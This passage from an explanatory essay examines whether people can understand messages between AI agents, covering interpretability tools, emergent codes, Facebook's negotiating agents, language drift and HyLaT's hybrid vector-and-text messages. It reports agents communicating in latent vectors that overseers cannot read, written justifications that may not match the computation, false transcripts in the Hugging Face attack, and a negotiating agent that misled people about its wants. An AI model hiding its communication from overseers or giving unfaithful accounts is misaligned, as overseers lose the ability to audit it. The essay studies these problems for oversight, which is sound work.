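The lens has a narrower vocabulary than the other tools. In its basic form, it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues also found that most of the model's features lie outside the part of the vector space that the lens covers, so a list of words can be accurate but omit most of what a hidden state contains.

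### Could these tools read agents' messages?

Andreas and colleagues translated messages that agents exchanged, but the tests of the newer tools described here all used hidden states within a single model. Liu notes that people need extra tools to interpret latent messages, so a natural next step would be to apply these newer tools to communication between agents.

Some kinds of message would be easier to interpret than others. The single hidden state that Ramesh and Li passed between copies of one model is close to what an activation oracle takes as input. A KV cache contains keys and values, so a tool would have to learn to interpret those or use the hidden states from which the sender computed them. An oracle could also recover the sender's prompt from a cache, which could be mistaken for an explanation of the sender's reasoning.

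A tool trained only on hidden states from ordinary text might describe latent reasoning badly. Bauer and colleagues still expect oracles to be especially useful for models that reason this way, because there is no written reasoning to read.

A test could give the sender information that the receiver lacks, as Cheng and colleagues did with their made-up facts. The tool would describe the message, and researchers would change one statement in the description and convert the edited version back into a vector. If the receiver's answer changed to match, that would be evidence that the translation was faithful. Made-up names would be a hard first test, because these descriptions most often get exact details wrong. Broader differences, such as whether a customer is angry or satisfied, would be easier for the tool to describe correctly.

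### Does structure make a code understandable?

A structured code might seem to need no such tools. The argument has three premises:

1. The code has parts, each with its own meaning.
2. Those meanings match concepts that people have.
3. The receiver uses the parts in the way people read them.

If all three are true, and people know how the parts combine, they can understand the messages.

The evidence that trained codes have clear parts is mixed. Chaabouni and colleagues found that some did, to a fair degree, while others described new objects just as well without them. Success at a task therefore doesn't show that a code has clear parts.

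A code can satisfy the first premise but not the second. Kharitonov and Baroni's sum-and-difference code has two perfectly regular parts, but it has no separate symbols for colour and shape. Carmeli and colleagues' code for lists of attributes satisfies both, but the researchers had grouped its training examples by human concepts. The same training produced only a poor match for QR codes.

Dividing a message into parts can also leave one part unreadable. In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send their reasoning as six latent vectors, which people can't read, followed by a short conclusion in text. In three-agent debates, these agents averaged 57.8% accuracy and generated 72 tokens per question, compared with 58.4% and 505 tokens for agents trained on the same data to write everything out.

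The vectors needn't correspond to separate steps of reasoning either. Mou and colleagues trained the model so that its hidden states just before the answer would resemble those it would have had after writing out its reasoning. This encourages the vectors to lead to the same answer, but doesn't require any of them to represent a particular reason. HyLaT's division into vectors and text therefore supports the first premise for the message as a whole, but isn't evidence that the latent part satisfies the second.

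The third premise is the one that can most easily fail without anyone noticing. The symbols in the image game seemed to name kinds of object until the agents used them for visual noise. The Hugging Face messages were mostly ordinary words, but an investigator who took "poisoned" in its usual sense would have misunderstood what the agents did next. The experiments with "mouse" and "penalty" give the premise some support, because changing the words changed the model's behaviour as a person would expect. But they tested how one model used its own hidden states, and a second agent might use the same vector differently.

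Structure isn't necessary for understanding, either. The lantern signals have no parts, but a villager who knows what each one means can follow them. Structure helps by leaving people fewer meanings to check, if each symbol keeps its meaning in every combination. They still have to test whether the receiver uses the symbols as they expect.

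## Messages designed to be readable

Designers can plan for human readers from the start instead of relying on tools to translate a code after the agents have settled on it. They can begin with human language and try to keep training from changing it, attach words to the symbols of a learned code, or send a short text alongside the vectors.

### Facebook's negotiating agents

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues trained agents at Facebook to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. Each agent has private values for the items, set so that the whole collection is worth 10 points to it but the two agents can never both score 10. The agents exchange messages, and then each reports the division it thinks they agreed on. If the reports differ, both score zero.

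The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised with a partner and learned from their scores using REINFORCE, which makes choices more likely when they lead to above-average rewards. At this stage, language drift became a problem. Language drift is the loss of ordinary meaning or grammar when agents start with human language but training rewards only success at a task.

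The reward in this game depends only on the final division, so in David Lewis's terms, English is just one of many codes that would work. If both agents keep learning, one agent's odd wording doesn't lower the reward once the other has adapted to it. Mike Lewis and his colleagues found that updating both agents led them away from human language, so they let only one agent learn and kept its partner as a fixed model built to imitate people. They also gave the learning agent one update on human dialogues after every four updates from reward.

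The paper appeared in June 2017, and at the end of July the press turned the problem into a story about machines getting out of control. IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment* reported that two agents, Bob and Alice, had found a quicker way to communicate, and printed some of their garbled dialogue. According to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017), the Sun newspaper asked "Are machines taking over?" and an Australian television channel called the incident an "artificial intelligence emergency".

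The Independent quotes Mike Lewis's explanation for ending those chats: "our interest was having bots who could talk to people". The researchers did not act out of alarm. His co-author Dhruv Batra replied in a post quoted by Netimperative that changing an experiment's parameters isn't the same as shutting down an AI. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, reports Batra's clarification that the researchers had reprogrammed the agents to use English.

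The paper doesn't include the garbled dialogue or any measurements showing that such a code was quicker than English. The "shutdown" seems to have been the kind of routine correction the paper had already described.

The precautions kept the agents' English understandable, but training on reward alone didn't make the agents better at negotiating with people. In the table below, a failed negotiation counts as zero. The agents that plan ahead consider ten possible messages, simulate five continuations of the conversation for each, and send the message with the best expected score.

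| Agent | Score against the imitation agent | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates people | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Trained on reward | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| Imitates people and plans ahead | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1% |
| Trained on reward and plans ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

A fixed partner discourages wording that it can't handle, but the learning agent can also discover the partner's weaknesses. The learning agents often rephrased the same demand turn after turn. This worked on the imitation agent, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

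The agents that trained on reward and planned ahead also developed a habit of starting counter-offers with "I agree" or "Deal", which people found frustrating. The sentences were still good English, but these words no longer meant that the agent accepted the offer. In the human negotiations, messages that began this way usually came near the end, and the other side rarely bargained any further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned to predict that these words would have the same effect.

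The paper's measure of human likeness, perplexity, couldn't isolate such changes. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the words people used, and lower is better. It rose from 5.47 to 5.86 with reward training. But Lewis and colleagues point out that an agent can become less like people because it bargains differently, even if its English is as good as before.

### Measuring drift

Researchers can separate a change in language from a change in strategy only if they know what each message was supposed to mean. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) used translation for this purpose in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second agent translates the English into German. Both agents first learned to translate by training on transcripts of talks. They then trained together on image captions that exist in all three languages.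 The first agent's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German caption, and neither agent saw the correct English caption.

The researchers compared each message with the human-written English caption using BLEU, which scores the overlap in short runs of words on a scale from 0 to 100. A falling English score indicates drift, and the German score measures success at the task.

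They also tried two additions to the reward. With both, it is

R = log p(German | message) + β₁ · log p(message) + β₂ · log p(image | message)

The second term comes from a language model and favours messages that look like English. The third comes from a model that matches captions with images, and favours messages that fit the picture. The weights β₁ and β₂ set the strength of these two terms. Lee and colleagues give the example of a message that should mean "2 elephants and 1 lion". With neither term, agents could agree on "floopy globber". With only the language model term, the message could be a sentence about democracy, as long as it was good English. With both, it might be "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

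These are the results when the language model had learned from Wikipedia articles:

| Training on the captions | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second agent only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both agents, task reward only | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both agents, with image term | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Both agents, with language-model term | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both agents, with both terms | 23.7 | 27.9 |

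Freezing the first agent prevents drift completely. Training it on the task reward alone raised the German score by 2.1 points but lowered the English score by almost 15. Adding both extra terms recovered most of the lost English points and improved the German score further, so keeping the messages readable did not reduce performance on this task.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints helped by narrowing the range of codes the agents had to search. The two extra models had also learned from data the agents never saw, including captioned photographs much like those in the test, so some of the improvement may come from that extra knowledge and not from readability.

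The language-model term alone sometimes made a message more fluent but less informative. One caption described an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The unconstrained agent's message was a jumble that ended with "table" six times, but it included "black", and the German translation mentioned both a man and something black he was wearing. With the language-model term, the message became "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", and both the message and the German translation lost the colour. Adding the image term restored "black".

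The most misleading change involved a single word. One model began to use "punk" for "child", in 15 of the 35 test examples where the English caption contained "child". Nothing in the training data connected the two words. The second agent still produced the German word for "child", but an English reader would have misunderstood the message. Lee and colleagues found no swaps like this when they used both constraints.

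BLEU is poor at detecting such swaps. If the correct caption is "a child sitting on a rock", then "a punk sitting on a rock" scores 54 on this one sentence, because most of its short runs of words match. "A kid is seated on a boulder" means almost the same thing as the caption but scores 0, because the two share no run of three words.

A more direct test would give the messages to a translator that had never trained with the sender. If this translator turned "punk" into the German for "punk", the drop in the German score would show how much the agents relied on private meanings. The negotiation results include a rough version of this test, since reward training helped against the practice partner but not against people. But people differ from that partner in more than their English, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of language.

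Both experiments used small networks that predate today's large language models, so they can't show how quickly a large model would drift. Private meanings can also develop without any training, as they did among the people who built block towers together and the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A language-model term would do little to prevent this, because the sentences are good English, and an image term wouldn't help with words for things nobody can photograph.

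### Labels for a learned code

A code can also begin without human words and get labels later. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, did this with a codebook of 16 entries, so each message takes four bits. Their agents search for targets on a simulated 20-by-20 grid where some obstacles move and each agent sees only the five-by-five area around itself. A separate part of each agent's network determines whether a message is worth sending.

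Teams of four agents succeeded 38.8% of the time with these messages, compared with 13.8% without communication and 35.2% when agents shared everything they saw. They used about 800 bits per run instead of 2,800. A version with continuous vectors succeeded only 28.8% of the time. A small set of symbols is easier for people to study than continuous vectors, and in this task it didn't reduce performance.

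After training, Farooq and Iqbal used clustering to relate the entries to four kinds of situation. Entries 1 to 4 were mainly associated with discovering a target, 5 to 8 with avoiding obstacles, 9 to 12 with requests for coordination, and 13 to 16 with status updates. The numbering of a learned codebook is normally arbitrary, so the researchers probably renumbered the entries afterwards to make each group consecutive.

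Four labels can't describe everything that 16 entries distinguish. The average information in an entry, its entropy *H*, was 3.1 bits. If every entry has exactly one label, the information that remains once you know the label is

H(entry | label) = H(entry) − H(label) ≥ 3.1 − log₂ 4 = 1.1 bits

So even with perfect labels, a reader would miss more than a third of the information in an average message. For example, entries 1 and 2 could both have the label "target discovery" while one means "come here" and the other means "I can handle this alone". That difference could matter more to the receiver than the label does.

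The labels are also based on when agents send an entry, which is weak evidence of what it means. The agents sent many messages when they discovered targets and almost none during routine travel. An entry that meant "keep away from me" might therefore be labeled "target discovery" just because it was often sent around the time of a discovery.

Researchers could test the labels better by replacing entry 2 with entry 6, holding everything else the receiver sees constant, and checking whether the receiver stops heading for a target and starts avoiding an obstacle. They could also give people the list of labels and ask them to predict the receiver's next move. Farooq and Iqbal report neither test. The labels therefore show that messages are related to the sender's situation, but not that a person who relied on the labels would understand the team.

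Human words can influence the code more if they are part of the training than if they are added afterwards. Lazaridou and colleagues taught their sender some human labels and also tested whether people could use its messages. Adding labels after training doesn't show whether people can. However, people have to supply the words for training, and the code may still have no good way to express a distinction they didn't think of.

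### Text beside vectors

Another compromise is to write only the important part of a message in words. Mou and colleagues' HyLaT system sends six latent vectors followed by a short written conclusion, such as "My answer is B". The vectors carry the explanation that an ordinary agent would write before this answer.

Training has two stages. In the first, a single model learns to produce such mixed messages, using its own written reasoning as a guide for the vectors. In the second, two agents exchange mixed messages and learn to use each other's vectors. Without the second stage, average accuracy fell from 57.8% to 43.6%, and 22% of the outputs had the wrong format.

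The main test was a debate in which three agents answered a question, read each other's messages and answered again. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks, followed by the number of tokens the agents generated per question. All the agents had trained on the same data. The "vectors only" agents exchanged no text between rounds but wrote a final answer.

| Model | Full text | Vectors only | HyLaT |
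|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.4%, 505 | 56.2%, 57 | 57.8%, 72 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68.1%, 749 | 69.2%, 57 | 70.2%, 72 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.8%, 545 | 54.5%, 46 | 56.7%, 66 |

The short text seems worth including for accuracy alone. HyLaT scored one to two points higher than the vectors-only version with all three models, using 15 to 20 more tokens. It took two to three times as long as the vectors-only version, but with Llama-3.2-1B that was only 1.5 seconds per question, compared with 5.5 for full text.

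The comparison with full text is less clear. With the smallest model, HyLaT scored 69.5% on the five benchmarks it had trained on, slightly above the 69.1% for full text. On the three unfamiliar benchmarks, full text scored 40.6% and HyLaT 38.3%. Written explanations may be more useful when a question differs from the training data. But Mou and colleagues tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters, and full text's lead on the unfamiliar benchmarks nearly disappears with the larger Llama model.

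The text also lets HyLaT agents work with ordinary agents that can't read the vectors. In mixed groups, accuracy rose and the agents generated fewer tokens as the share of HyLaT agents increased. The gain in accuracy could come from the extra training that HyLaT agents receive rather than from combining text and vectors.

### What the vectors add to the text

A person who reads a HyLaT debate can follow what each agent concluded but not why. To find out how the agents used the vectors, Mou and colleagues looked at the model's attention weights. In the second round, an agent producing its own vectors gave most weight to the other agent's vectors. When it wrote its answer, it gave weight to both the other agent's text and its own vectors. Mou and colleagues warn that attention patterns aren't causal explanations. A model can give a token a lot of weight without that token changing its answer.

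They also found that vectors from the same benchmark cluster together, and take this as a sign that the vectors encode the content of the task. However, the benchmarks differ in question and answer format as well as subject, so vectors that encoded only whether the answer should be a word like "yes" or a letter like "B" might form similar clusters.

A third result is that HyLaT's accuracy stayed stable when the researchers added moderate random noise to the vectors. They credit the text, which protects the answer from noise. But accuracy would also stay stable if the receivers made little use of the vectors. The missing control is a debate in which agents keep their written answers but receive vectors from a different question. If accuracy stayed the same, the text would account for most of it. If it fell, the vectors would carry something important that a person reading only the text would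 miss.

This design doesn't guarantee that the two parts of a message agree. In some second-stage training examples, the first-round answers are wrong, and training scores only the final round. Training could therefore produce first-round vectors that point towards the right answer while the text beside them gives the wrong one. This would help the team, but a reader would see one agent argue for B and its partner switch to A for no visible reason.

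A mismatch can also be deliberate. *When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) concludes that checking the visible text can't establish that the hidden part is sound.

A reader could still rely on the text if it were enough to predict what the receiver does. Suppose the visible message is "My answer is B" in 100 cases, and the receiver chooses B in 80 of them. If researchers keep the text but swap in vectors from other questions, and the receiver chooses B in only 50, the vectors made a large difference that the text didn't reveal. If it still chooses B in about 80, the text is probably an adequate record for this purpose. A designer could measure this difference for every new version of a system and go back to full text if it became too large.

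### Whether text is enough

The simplest way to avoid this gap is to have agents write everything in words. Liu points out that a text exchange is also an audit log and a debugging tool. People can search it, quote it and compare it with what the agents did next. Without the agents' text messages, investigators of the Hugging Face attack would have had much more trouble reconstructing how it developed. In some settings, using text also does not reduce accuracy, as the results for the smallest HyLaT model show, though the agents using text in that test generated seven times as many tokens.

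According to Liu, the field has settled on using natural language for final answers and justifications, and latent messages for the steps in between. The justifications are the weak point, because an agent that reasons in vectors could give a plausible explanation in words that doesn't describe the computation that led to its answer.

Writing out every step narrows this gap but doesn't close it, because a language model still computes with hidden states before it writes each word. The Jacobian lens and activation oracles have both revealed words that a model never wrote, so even a complete transcript can omit what a reader most wants to know. Parts of a transcript can also be false, as they were in some Hugging Face transcripts.

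Even text that people understand perfectly can mislead them about what the sender wants. In one negotiation that Lewis and colleagues at Facebook published in *Deal or no deal*, two hats were worth five points each to the agent, and the books and the ball were worth nothing to it. The agent first asked for the hats and the books. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats and offered the rest. The person accepted and got 6 points, while the agent got the maximum of 10. The paper describes asking for worthless items and then conceding them as a tactic that people use regularly.

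The agent's first request suggested that it wanted the books, though they were worth nothing to it. An ambitious opening offer isn't a lie, and the agent may have picked up the habit from the human negotiations. The message was readable, and it was also faithful as defined here, because the person acted on it in its ordinary sense. The researchers knew the books were worthless to the agent because they had the list of values it was bargaining with, but someone who had only the conversation couldn't have known.
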